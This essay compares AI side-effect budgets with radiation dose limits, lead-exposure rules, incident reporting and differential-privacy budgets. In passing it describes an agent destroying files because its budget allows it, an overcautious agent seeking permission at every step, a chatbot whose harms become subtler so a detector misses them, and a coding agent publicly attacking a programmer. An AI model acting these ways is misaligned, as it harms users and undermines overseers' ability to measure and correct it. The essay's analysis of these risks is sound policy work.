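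Recent proposals for AI budgets mostly don't address how to divide a limit among competing companies. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's account covers only one company's agents. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide a risk budget among the datasets, hardware and models of a single AI system. They say that further components could represent interactions among several systems, but they don't propose a way to divide a limit among competing companies. Their rule also requires only that the combined risk stay within the combined budget, so one component can exceed its share if another uses less. If companies shared a budget under this rule, each might exceed its share and count on the others to use less.

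### Dividing the allowance among companies

If people who choose to use several chatbots had a total limit of an hour a day, they could divide that time themselves, and there would be no need to assign each company a share. Assigning shares makes more sense when the people affected have no choice, as with unwanted messages or a flood of fake reviews.

Suppose a regulator decides that a country can tolerate 100 million unsolicited messages a year from AI agents, and five companies want to send them. Equal shares would give each company 20 million messages. This is simple, but a start-up with 10,000 customers would get as much as a company with 50 million customers. A company could also split in two to get a second share. ICRP raises the same concern about radiation sources, and British rules address it by treating facilities as one source if an operator can manage their waste as a whole. A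 similar test for AI would count apps as one source if the same company controlled them.

Shares based on past use would cause less disruption, but they would reward the heaviest users. A company that sent 60% of last year's messages would get 60 million. Companies that expected this would have a reason to send more messages before the rule began. The European Union gave away most of its early carbon permits, largely on the basis of past emissions, and some electricity companies made large profits by charging customers for permits they had received free.

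An auction avoids rewarding past harm and raises money that could compensate the people affected. But a rich company might keep rivals out by buying more than it needs, so the regulator would have to cap each company's purchases. Auctions and trading also control only the total. All 100 million messages could still go to the same million people, 100 each, unless a separate limit capped how many each person could receive.

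Any fixed division of a limit makes it hard to accommodate newcomers. The Dutch limit of 0.1 mSv per site keeps a person's total dose within 1 mSv only if no more than ten sites affect that person. A regulator could reserve some of the allowance for new companies, as some water budgets do for future growth, or make shares expire each year. Permanent shares would give today's companies a valuable asset and a reason to oppose any later cut.

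Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are like farm runoff because a regulator can't find everyone who runs one at home, though it can easily find the large AI companies. Suppose the large companies send 60 million messages and everyone else sends 40 million. If the companies halve their messages while everyone else's double, the total rises from 100 million to 110 million. The people receiving the messages would be worse off even though the companies had made the cuts they agreed to.

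## Must exposure be reduced even below the limit?

An operator that stays within its share of a limit may still be causing harm that it could cheaply prevent. For about fifty years, American radiation rules have therefore required employers to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), even when they are already far below the limit. For example, if a worker receives 10 mSv a year under a 50 mSv limit, and a $200 sheet of lead would halve that dose, the employer should buy the lead. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop this duty, which it says had become vague and expensive.

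### Three principles

ALARA is one of three principles behind ICRP's advice:

- Justification: a decision that exposes people to radiation should do more good than harm.
- Limitation: nobody's dose should exceed the limits.
- Optimisation: the size of doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. This is ALARA.

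Each principle deals with cases that the others miss. Radioactive paint on a toy might give a child a tiny dose, well within any limit, but a glowing toy does too little good to justify even that. A repair crew might keep its collective dose lowest by giving the whole job to its fastest welder, but the limit caps the dose that welder can receive. Optimisation applies to exposures that are worthwhile and within the limit but larger than they need to be. Under the linear no-threshold model, reducing these exposures still prevents some cancers.

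According to the NRC, ICRP asked in 1959 for doses "as low as practicable", and later wording put more emphasis on what was reasonable.

### What counts as reasonable

An employer lists ways to reduce the dose from a job, such as shielding, robots or better planning, and estimates how much collective dose each would avert and what it would cost. It then adopts the measures that cost less than the averted dose is worth. The NRC values averted dose at $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is one rem (10 mSv) to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people.

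A notice in the Federal Register (2022) explains where this price comes from. The NRC multiplied $9.0 million, the value of preventing one death, by a risk of 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem:

$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220

The $9.0 million reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $900 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

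The NRC priced a person-rem at $1,000 until 1995 and then at $2,000. The 1995 calculation valued a life at only $3 million. The price has risen since, even though the estimated risk per person-rem has fallen, because the agency now puts a higher dollar value on life, partly owing to inflation.

Suppose ten workers are about to replace a valve and would each receive 10 mSv, or 10 person-rem in total. The employer considers three measures, and each row assumes that the measures above it are already in place:

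| Measure | Cost | Dose averted (person-rem) | Cost per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush the pipes first | $4,000 | 4 | $1,000 |
| Add lead shielding | $12,000 | 3 | $4,000 |
| Use a robot for the last stage | $25,000 | 2 | $12,500 |

The employer should flush the pipes and add the shielding, which leaves each worker with 3 mSv. The robot fails the test because it would cost about $21.6 million for each death it prevented.

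The employer has to judge each measure separately. Together, the three would cost $41,000 and avert 9 person-rem, or about $4,600 per person-rem, so the robot would pass because its cost was averaged with those of the cheaper measures.

Reducing radiation exposure can create other dangers. In *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026), Kathryn Higley, president of the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker who wears full protective equipment and a respirator because of ALARA. The equipment slows the worker down and may cause heat stress, which could do more harm than a low dose of radiation.

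### The 2026 proposal

The NRC would delete ALARA from its regulations and require a "graded approach to dose management", in which specific duties begin at set doses. Employers would have to train workers likely to receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor individual doses above 5 mSv, a tenth of the limit, as they already do. The agency would still accept the $5,200 test for any further protective measure, so an employer could reject one that cost more and let workers receive the dose, as long as it stayed within the limits.

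For public exposure, the NRC plans guidance with a cut-off at 0.25 mSv (25 millirem) a year, a quarter of the 1 mSv limit. Below the cut-off, an operator would not have to consider reducing the dose. Between the cut-off and the limit, it could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to reduce the dose. This would be one acceptable method, and operators could propose others.

The cut-off applies to the dose each person receives, however many people are exposed. If a plant gave 0.2 mSv a year to each of 10,000 people, the total would be 200 person-rem, or about $1 million at the NRC's own price. A filter that halved the dose for $100,000 a year would be worth five times its cost, but the operator would not have to consider it. Real plants are unlikely to expose so many people to that much, but adding a cut-off on collective dose would cover such a case.

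The proposal would also raise the constraint on radioactive emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The NRC calculates that 70 years of exposure at the constraint would then add a fatal cancer risk of 8.7 in 10,000, up from 3.5. Earlier studies of 412 facilities found none above 0.1 mSv and most at or below 0.01 mSv, so few of those facilities would have needed the change. An operator whose emissions exceeded the new constraint would have to report them every year and consider fixes that were worth their cost. If no fix was worth its cost, the operator could ask for a higher constraint below the public limit.

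The general dose limits would not change, but the NRC would make exceptions easier to get. Any operator could apply for a higher public limit in a particular case, and the agency would remove the current 5 mSv cap on such requests. It says it would probably approve higher limits outside a site's boundary only for short periods or small populations.

The NRC estimates that the whole package would save industry $9.53 million a year and regulators almost $1 million. At $5,200 per person-rem, the industry savings are worth about 1,830 person-rem. If 100,000 workers each received an extra 0.18 mSv a year, which would double the typical dose at a nuclear power station, the added harm would cancel nearly all of those savings. The agency also expects benefits it could not quantify. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, says removing ALARA will especially help companies design new, smaller reactors.

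The US Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, had already dropped ALARA in January 2026 and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, did not directly replace it. The department said in Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026) that it was still working out what specific changes its standards needed.

The NRC does not appear to have issued its final radiation rule by early December 2026. President Trump's executive order set a deadline of 23 November, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), but a September timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives the date as 17 February 2027. In October the agency finalised a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor projects, which *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*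 (2026) describes as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order.

### Had "reasonable" lost its meaning?

The NRC argues that the requirement to take reasonable steps to reduce dose gradually became an expectation that operators would use any available means, with no sensible stopping point. The amount companies will pay to avert a person-rem varies widely, but the agency says it is generally well above the agency's own figure. A company that spends $20,000 per person-rem is paying about $34 million for each death it prevents, and that money could probably save more lives elsewhere.

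In Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Nieh compares ALARA to telling drivers on a 55 mph road to go as slowly as reasonably achievable, without their knowing whether that means 50, 45 or 25. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees that people need a number because "reasonable" is "too loosey-goosey".

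The comparison helps Nieh less than it seems to. Many American states have both a posted speed limit and a rule against driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions. The second rule is vague, but it covers fog and ice, which a fixed limit can't.

The NRC could also have kept the duty and used $5,200 per person-rem to define "reasonable". Katy Huff, a former US assistant secretary for nuclear energy, told McDermott that she had expected the agency to clarify the word without scrapping ALARA. The agency considered clarifying ALARA but, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), thought this would probably not settle the matter. Perhaps old habits would have persisted despite a new definition. But the planned guidance uses the same price to make decisions objective, so vagueness alone is a weak reason for dropping the duty.

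Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, says that without ALARA, companies would lose the incentive to maintain the practices that protect people. The NRC and the industry expect doses to stay low because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says companies won't "let everything run up to the limits". That is plausible for existing plants, which already have shielding and procedures, but less reassuring for new designs, where a company could save money by installing less shielding.

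The NRC attributes today's low worker doses to efforts "generally founded on ALARA practices", so those doses don't show that ALARA is unnecessary. Low doses were also one reason the agency gave for not adopting ICRP's stricter limit, which averages 20 mSv a year. If ALARA helped keep doses low, removing it would weaken the case for leaving the American limit at 50 mSv a year. Richardson calculates that a full career at that limit would add about 20 percentage points to a worker's risk of cancer. Higley suggests that the United States may need to align with the international limit if it drops ALARA.

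That seems a reasonable trade, because a lower limit of 20 mSv should require little of employers beyond paperwork if doses stay low without ALARA, and workers will need that limit if doses rise.

### A budget, graded duties or a price?

A side-effect budget has the same weakness as a dose limit without ALARA. An operator gains nothing by reducing side effects until they approach the cap, and it may treat the unused part as an allowance to spend. The NRC's proposed extension for workers would similarly make dose they did not receive in earlier years available later.

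The problem also arises when an agent chooses actions to maximise its reward R while keeping total side effects S below a budget B. The agent gives side effects no weight until the budget starts to constrain it, so it might destroy a useful file to save one second if its budget still allowed deletions.

Telling the agent to keep side effects as low as reasonably achievable would bring back the problem of deciding when to stop reducing them. An overcautious agent might ask permission before every step, until its users approved requests without reading them or stopped using it.

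Graded duties and prices are two ways to make the instruction more precise. Imagine that a company's agents permanently destroy 800 customer files a year. A confirmation step would save 400 of them for $2,000, or $5 each. Longer backups would then save another 200 for $6,000, or $30 each. Human review would save 160 of the last 200 for $40,000, or $250 each. The table shows what a company that only wanted to minimise its costs would do:

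| Rule | Measures adopted | Files lost per year | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000 files | None | 800 | $0 |
| Same cap, plus a duty above 100 files to adopt any measure costing less than $50 per file | Confirmation and backups | 200 | $8,000 |
| Charge of $50 per lost file, with no cap | Confirmation and backups | 200 | $18,000, including $10,000 in charges |

The cap alone changes nothing here because the company is already below it. A cap of 200 would achieve as much as the other rules, but whoever set it would need to know beforehand what each measure cost.

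The duty and the charge save the same files but create different incentives afterwards. If an engineer could find a way to save 100 more files for $3,000, the company would be $2,000 better off under the charge. Under the duty, the discovery would only add $3,000 to the company's costs, so the company would have a reason not to look for it. The company would also have a reason to exaggerate what each measure costs, so someone outside it would need to check those figures.

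A charge works badly if the price is wrong. If losing a file costs a customer $500, human review at $250 per file is worthwhile, but a charge of $50 won't persuade the company to introduce it. A charge also doesn't limit the total number of files lost. If the company's business doubles, its agents may destroy twice as many files, and the company can pay for them all. The charge compensates customers only if the money goes to them.

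A per-unit penalty is therefore most useful when each unit does about the same harm and someone can estimate it. A cap matters more when harm rises steeply beyond some point, as when fake reviews exceed what moderators can remove. An operator can use both by having the agent maximise R − pS, where p is the penalty for one unit of side effect, while keeping S below the cap B. The penalty strength λ in attainable utility preservation is a per-unit penalty of this kind.

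Choosing p is difficult. The NRC's $5,200 is based on decades of cancer research and on estimates of what people will pay for safety. An operator could estimate the cost of a lost file from the work needed to recreate it, but nobody has a comparable figure for a user's lost confidence in their own judgment. For harms like that, graded duties are more practical because they can specify an action, such as investigating a rise in heavy use, without putting a price on the harm.

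### When exposure helps the person exposed

A worker gains nothing from inhaling a solvent, and the job would be just as valuable in clean air, so the only argument against reducing exposure is the cost of doing so. An hour with an AI system, by contrast, may both help and harm the user, and cutting that hour would remove both effects.

People also differ in how much they benefit. Suppose each half-hour with a chatbot does 2 units of harm. One person's first three half-hours bring benefits of 10, 4 and 1 units, so this person should stop after an hour. Another gets 10, 8 and 5 units, perhaps because they are using it to learn a language. A one-hour limit would deprive the second person of 3 units of net benefit.

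Medical radiation is a closer comparison than solvents. Michigan Public gives the dose from a whole-body CT scan as about one rem (10 mSv), ten times the public's annual limit. At a fatal cancer risk of 5% per sievert, the scan adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying of cancer. That risk is well worth taking for someone who may be bleeding internally, but probably not for a healthy person who is curious.

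ICRP sets no dose limit for patients, because a limit could prevent a scan or treatment that would do more good than harm. It relies on justification and optimisation instead. Justification happens at three levels: whether radiation has a proper place in medicine, whether a given procedure generally helps patients with a given problem, and whether it will help this patient.

Optimisation in medical imaging means using the lowest dose that still gives a readable scan, since a hospital has to repeat a scan that is too blurred to read. ICRP recommends diagnostic reference levels, which are benchmark doses for common examinations, usually set so that about three-quarters of hospitals are below them. A hospital whose typical dose is above the benchmark should find out why, but a doctor may still exceed it for a patient who needs a clearer image.

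Benchmarks like these could work for chatbots. If one company's tutoring chatbot kept students talking for much longer than its competitors' did, with no better results, the company would have to explain why. The comparison would catch needless exposure without limiting a student who needed more help. But it would miss a problem that all the companies shared, just as a hospital benchmark is too lenient if most hospitals use too much radiation.

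The medical rules also distinguish between the patient and other people. Under the NRC's 2026 proposal, a consenting adult who has been told the risks could receive up to 50 mSv per course of treatment while caring at home for a patient treated with radioactive material. Other members of the public could receive only 5 mSv. The caregiver's exposure helps the patient, but a neighbour may gain nothing from being exposed.

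AI systems can also affect several groups at once. When someone uses an AI note-taker in a meeting, that person gets the notes, while the others may be recorded without getting them. A single budget for the product would apply the same limit to everyone.

The comparison with medicine is weakest on who decides whether an exposure is worthwhile. A doctor can judge whether a scan is justified and, ideally, earns nothing extra by ordering a second one. Most chatbot users have no one in that role. They know better than a regulator whether a conversation was useful, but they may not notice slow harms, and some companies earn more when people use their chatbots for longer. An independent body could at least handle the second level of justification by testing whether a chatbot sold for a purpose such as relieving loneliness helps the people it is meant for.

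## Who measures exposure, and what happens when a limit is reached?

American employers who use lead must measure how much lead their workers breathe and offer blood tests to those with substantial exposure. If a worker's blood lead level gets too high, the employer must move the worker away from lead without cutting their pay. OSHA's *Lead* sets out these duties for most workplaces outside construction, and many apply well before exposure reaches the legal limit.

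### From air sample to medical removal

Suppose a worker at a battery factory wears a small pump that draws air through a filter for a whole shift. A laboratory finds 40 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. That is below the limit of 50 but above the action level of 30, so the employer must repeat the measurement at least every six months and train the worker every year. If the worker spends more than 30 days a year above the action level, the employer must also offer regular blood tests.

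An action level is useful because one sample is a poor guide to a whole year. Dust levels vary from day to day, and the standard allows measurement errors of up to 20%, so a worker whose sample shows 40 may well breathe more than 50 on some days.

Blood tests also detect lead that an air sampler does not measure. The California Department of Public Health says workers swallow lead dust as well as inhaling it. Suppose the battery worker's blood contains 62 micrograms of lead per 100 grams (about a decilitre), and a second test within two weeks gives 61. Both results are above 60, so the employer must move the worker to a job where the air is below the action level. An average of 50 over several tests also requires removal, unless the latest result is below 40.

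The worker then has a blood test every month and returns to the old job after two consecutive results below 40. The gap between 60 and 40 keeps people from moving back and forth, since someone who returned at 59 might have to leave again within weeks.

The employer must maintain the worker's earnings and seniority for up to 18 months. Otherwise, a worker who feared losing wages would have good reason to refuse the blood test, which the employer must offer but the worker can decline. Pay protection also makes high blood lead expensive for the employer, who can avoid the expense by cleaning the air.

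The weak point is the numbers, which date from 1978. OSHA (2022) acknowledged that lead can harm adults at blood levels below 60, and even below the 40 at which they may return to work. It asked for comments on lowering both figures. Two states have already done so:

| | Federal rule | Michigan | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal after a high result | 60, confirmed by a second test | 30 | 30 |
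| Removal after lower results over time | Average of 50 | Above 20 on three tests in a row, or on all tests in six months | 20 on two monthly tests, or as a six-month average |
| Return to work | Below 40 | Below 15 | 15 |
| Limit in air | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Action level in air | 30 | 30 | 2 |

The Michigan figures come from Michigan State University. The California figures come from the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Lead Exposure Assessment, Medical Surveillance & Reporting to Employees* and Chan (2025), *Basis for the New Lead PEL*. Under the federal rule, a worker whose blood lead stayed at 35 for years could keep the same job. In California, the employer would have to remove that worker, and would have needed a written plan to reduce the level once it reached 10.

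Employers must keep exposure and medical records for at least 40 years, or for the length of the job plus 20 years if that is longer. Slow harms are hard to study without such records. The pooled study of nuclear workers, for example, followed people for an average of 35 years.

### Change the source first

Safety specialists rank ways of protecting workers in a hierarchy of controls. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* puts removing the hazard first, followed by replacing it with something safer, engineering controls such as ventilation, administrative controls such as shorter shifts, and finally protective equipment. The first three rank highest because they work without much effort from anyone, while a respirator protects only a worker who wears it properly every day.

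The lead standard applies this order. If workers are over the limit for more than 30 days a year, the employer must improve equipment and working methods as far as feasible, and may use respirators only for the exposure that remains. When deciding whether a worker has reached the action level, the employer must measure exposure as if the worker wore no respirator, so handing out respirators doesn't end the duty to monitor.

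A side-effect budget rations exposure, so it is an administrative control and ranks fourth out of five. For an AI agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files, the hierarchy might look like this:

| Control | Lead dust | Wrongly deleted files |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Redesign the product to need no lead | Take away the agent's permission to delete |
| Substitution | Use a safer metal | Let the agent archive files instead |
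| Engineering | Enclose the machine and extract the dust | Keep backups that the agent can't alter |
| Administrative | Limit hours near the machine | Cap deletions per day |
| Protective equipment | Give workers respirators | Tell customers to keep their own copies |

An operator that starts by capping deletions may spend months arguing over the right number when archiving would have made most of them harmless. A cap is still useful if the agent's job requires permanent deletion, or as a safeguard if the backups fail.

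For chatbots, improving the replies ranks above limiting how long people use them. OpenAI's GPT-5 update, for instance, reduced substandard replies without requiring anyone to use the chatbot less. But CDC also warns that substitutes can carry new risks, and a chatbot that discourages attachment might turn away someone who badly needs to talk.

### Spreading the exposure around

An employer can also meet a limit by sharing a dirty job among more people. If the air at one machine contains 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, two workers who each spend half a shift there and the other half in clean air will average 50. The lead standard permits this if the employer keeps a schedule of who worked where, for how long and at what exposure level.

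Rotating workers through a job can prevent harms that have a threshold, but for cancer it may only spread the same total risk across more people. Hexavalent chromium, for example, carries a lung cancer risk of more than 1% even at OSHA's limit of 5 micrograms per cubic metre. If a job exposes one worker to 20 micrograms per cubic metre all day, that worker's added risk is at least 4% under a linear model. If four workers share the job equally, each complies with the limit and has an added risk of at least 1%, so the expected number of cancers is the same.

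OSHA's chromium standard therefore prohibits rotating workers to comply with the limit, as The Fabricator's *OSHA's new hexavalent chromium standard* explains. But OSHA's *Clarification of the Hexavalent Chromium Final Rule* (2006) says employers may still rotate workers for other reasons, such as training them in several tasks. The same schedule can be legal or illegal depending on why the employer chose it, and inspectors would have difficulty determining the reason unless the employer had written it down.

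### Contractors and dose registers

Nuclear plants hire thousands of short-term workers for refuelling and repairs. A contractor could stay under the limit at each of several plants but still exceed it overall, so the NRC keeps a national register that adds up each person's doses.

The NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* shows how much separate employer reports can understate workers' doses. That year, 22,509 people wore dosimeters for two or more employers. Their average measurable dose was 1.0 mSv when each employer's report was counted separately, but 2.1 mSv when the NRC added up the reports for each person. Adding up the reports also raised the number of these workers with doses between 20 and 30 mSv from 5 to 16.

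Nobody in the register exceeded the annual limit of 50 mSv in 2024, and only seven people did so in the previous ten years. Of the 130 people above 20 mSv, 112 had worked for only one of the reporting employers, so contractors did not account for most of the highest doses. The worry about contractors is still reasonable, since their average dose was about 60% higher than everyone else's, but the evidence doesn't suggest that many are exceeding the limit.

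However, the register omits sites that individual states license and sites that belong to the Energy Department, which has its own register. That register covered more than 208,000 people between 2015 and 2024, according to ORISE's *10 Year Summary of DOE Occupational Exposure Data*. Employers also report once a year, so the register can show that someone exceeded the limit but can't prevent it. To prevent that, each new employer has to find out what dose the worker has already received that year.

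The NRC's 2026 proposal would introduce a threshold for reporting workers' monitoring results. If the threshold applied to each site separately, the register could understate a worker's total dose. In 2024, about seven in ten of the measurable doses that employers reported for these workers were under 1 mSv. If employers no longer had to report doses that small, someone who received 0.9 mSv at each of five plants would be missing from the register despite a total dose of 4.5 mSv.

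A register cannot correct a false reading. In late 2011, an executive of a subcontractor at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had workers cover their dosimeters with lead plates so that their recorded doses would stay under the limit and they could keep working. Workers who lose their income when they reach the limit have a reason to go along with such a scheme, which is another argument for pay protection.

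Honest checking can introduce errors too. The NRC says that when a dose seems to exceed the limit, employers often reassess it and conclude that it did not, partly because first estimates tend to be high. Reassessing these doses is sensible, but nobody has the same reason to recheck a reading that is too low.

### Who could measure exposure to AI?

AI companies are like an employer that owns all the air samplers, though each company can see only how its own product is used. Doctors and families may see the harm but not the conversations. Gomez and colleagues call this split "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for mandatory reporting.

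A national register of chatbot use would be far more intrusive than a register of radiation doses. The NRC needs little more than an identity and a few dose figures for about 90,000 people. A useful record of chatbot exposure would also include what people used the chatbot for, which few people would want a government or a rival company to hold.

The lead standard suggests a partial answer. An examining doctor may tell the employer about the effects of lead but not about unrelated conditions. If the employer chose the first doctor, the worker can choose a second. Similarly, an independent auditor could examine detailed records from volunteers and tell the company only whether a pattern of use seemed harmful.

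The auditor wouldn't need records from everyone. Under US regulations (eCFR), an employer that samples only some of its chromium-exposed workers must choose those with the highest expected exposure. The auditor could similarly focus on volunteers who use chatbots for many hours a day, most of whom an ordinary survey would miss. These volunteers may still differ from heavy users who refuse to take part.

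Removal would also need an equivalent of pay protection. Someone who loses access to a companion chatbot may also lose a study aid or a way of organising their work. People would be more willing to report problems if a company could restrict only the harmful use. Similarly, a company that suspends an AI customer-service agent could have staff take over its work, so that customers don't suffer for reporting the agent's mistakes.

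### When the system adapts to the measure

Measuring lead dust doesn't change the dust, but employers sometimes change their behaviour in response. The lead standard forbids one such response, which is giving workers drugs as a precaution to keep their blood lead down. These drugs could improve the test results while the workers went on breathing the same dust.

With AI, the system itself may adapt to the measure. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot. The first gives 100 harmful replies, and the company's detector catches half. The second gives 120, but they are subtler and the detector catches only 30%. The detector therefore counts 50 harmful replies from the first version and 36 from the second, so the company releases the second, which is more harmful. This can happen without anyone cheating or the chatbot intending to evade the detector. Training on the detector's count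 can have the same effect without anyone comparing versions, because it strengthens whatever behaviour lowers the count.

Bajaj cites a 2026 study by Pandey of seven ways AI agents fail in use, which found that no standard metric detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. This shows that a steady score can hide a large change in something nobody is measuring, though it doesn't prove that selecting for accuracy caused the loss of variety.

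Companies can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training and out of decisions about which version to release. They can also measure outcomes in people, such as sleep or time with friends, which a chatbot can't improve just by phrasing its replies differently. But a company that adjusts its product every time it does badly on an outside test will eventually be selecting for versions that pass that test, so auditors would need to keep developing new tests.

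### Ten incidents and eight questions

Governments are beginning to require AI companies to report serious incidents. In 2026, Gomez and colleagues tested how well such rules might work by designing their own set of eight criteria and applying it to ten cases. They started from 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI law and from fields such as public health and finance. The final eight ask, in order:

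1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Is it a danger that needs action before any harm appears, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model or loss of control over it?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5)?
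6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness?

The possible results were "escalate" for incidents that need an international response, "alert" for those that call for sharing information or offering help, and "discard".

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
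| Grok users made sexualised images of real people | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
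| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate |
| Pro-Russian websites planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events with a clear cause, such as the espionage. They were harder to apply to the Grok images and the psychological harm. No one could say whether a particular user would have suffered the same harm without the chatbot. Radiation specialists usually can't tell which worker's cancer came from radiation either, which is one reason they limit doses instead of waiting for proof in each case.

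Both cases escalated only because the fourth question let the researchers group many small harms together. California's SB 53 has no provision for grouping harms this way. The EU's AI Act mentions harm that spreads at scale, but Gomez and colleagues found no working method in it for detecting a pattern.

Severity remained hard to assess even when the harms were grouped. By the scale's numerical descriptions, neither case reached level 4 in any one category. Each reached level 3 in several, but the scale had no way to combine them. The paper still reports that both passed the severity test as a group, so the result seems to have depended on the researchers' judgment, and other assessors might have decided differently.

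Gomez and colleagues also object to rules that apply only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late to contain the theft. By contrast, the World Health Organization requires countries to report even one case of smallpox.

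Other rules are too vague to apply. One EU rule is triggered by a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer can't easily tell from its logs when a breach has happened.

The researchers chose the ten cases themselves, and so small a selection can't show how often such rules would fail. They also applied their own criteria in the test, and they based their criticisms of SB 53 and the EU Act on reading the laws as they stood in April 2026. Still, the missing provision for combining incidents is a clear gap, which anyone can confirm by checking the text.

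Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns. Better access to the AI companies' records would not have revealed the pattern, even if the companies had pooled them.

### Watching for a change in the rate

Incident rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end. An ongoing harm such as emotional dependence has neither, and if it affects users in many countries, it always meets a cross-border test. Regulators must then either treat it as a permanent emergency, which people would soon ignore, or never respond to it.

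The monitoring that Gomez and colleagues propose would instead trigger a response when the rate of a harm exceeds a set tolerance. They draw on how banks track fraud losses and on the Bank of England's requirement that firms state how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Such monitoring first needs agreed categories of harm. Under the international Basel II rules, banks could compare their losses only after agreeing on how to categorize them.

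AI companies have no such shared categories yet. OpenAI's category for signs of psychosis or mania overlaps with Anthropic's "disempowerment potential", but they don't measure the same thing. With common definitions and continuous measurements, someone could decide what requires a report, such as a sudden jump, a sustained rise or a measurement above a fixed maximum.

The monitoring would need very large samples. In the earlier example, a detector flags about 1,700 of a million users for signs of psychosis, and about 1,000 of those flags are false. A 10% rise in true cases would add only 70 flags, less than the random variation of about 80 in either direction. Among 10 million users, the same rise would be detectable, because it would add 700 flags against a random variation of about 260. The largest companies have enough users for this, but a small companion app might not.

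A tolerance can also let slow growth go unreported. If the company recalculates its baseline every year and reports only rises above 10%, it will never have to report a harm that grows by 9% a year, even though that harm more than doubles in nine years. Keeping the original baseline would prevent this, provided the company also kept its old detector running alongside each new one. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a change in the measurements came from the harm or from the new detector.

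## Do cumulative budgets work in computer systems?

Software can enforce a running total more strictly than an employer can, because it can block an action before it happens. The best-developed example is differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. Its users keep a "privacy budget", and mathematicians have proved how privacy losses from separate releases add up. According to the US standards agency NIST, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used the method.

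### Adding up privacy losses

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives a survey technique from 1965 as a simple case. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Tax cheats then say yes 75% of the time and honest people 25% of the time, so a yes is weak evidence against anyone. The researcher can still estimate how common cheating is, because if 10% of people cheat, about 30% will say yes.

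A cheat is three times as likely as an honest person to say yes. Differential privacy turns that ratio into a general limit. Take any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

P(result in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, second dataset) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for rare results that break the bound. In the tax survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1.

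If the researcher asks the same person ten times, with new coin flips each time, ten yeses are about 59,000 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest person. Each answer reveals little, but the ten together are enough to identify a cheat. The epsilons add up to 11, and e^11 is roughly 59,000.

Simple addition always gives a valid total. A hundred queries at ε = 0.1 cost at most 10, which allows a ratio of about 22,000. That is the worst case, in which every answer points the same way. Usually some answers suggest that a person's data are in the dataset and others suggest the opposite, so they partly cancel. The advanced composition theorem, as *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) states it, takes this into account for k queries:

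ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

With a failure probability δ′ of one in a million, the same hundred queries have a total privacy loss of 5.26 + 1.05 = 6.31, which allows a ratio of about 550. For fewer than 35 queries of this size, simple addition gives a lower total than the theorem. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) notes that improving on simple addition requires accepting some extra chance of failure, and derives the exact bound when that chance is accepted.

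An analyst often chooses the next query after seeing the last answer, much as an AI agent chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) showed that a running budget works almost as well for queries chosen this way as for queries fixed in advance, even if nobody knows beforehand how much of the budget each query will use.

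These proofs depend on knowing the size of each loss. Whoever runs a private query adds the random noise, so they can calculate ε exactly. An operator has no exact figure for the harm done by an agent's email. The operator could still keep a running total in the same way, but it would be a total of estimates.

### Choosing and resetting a privacy budget

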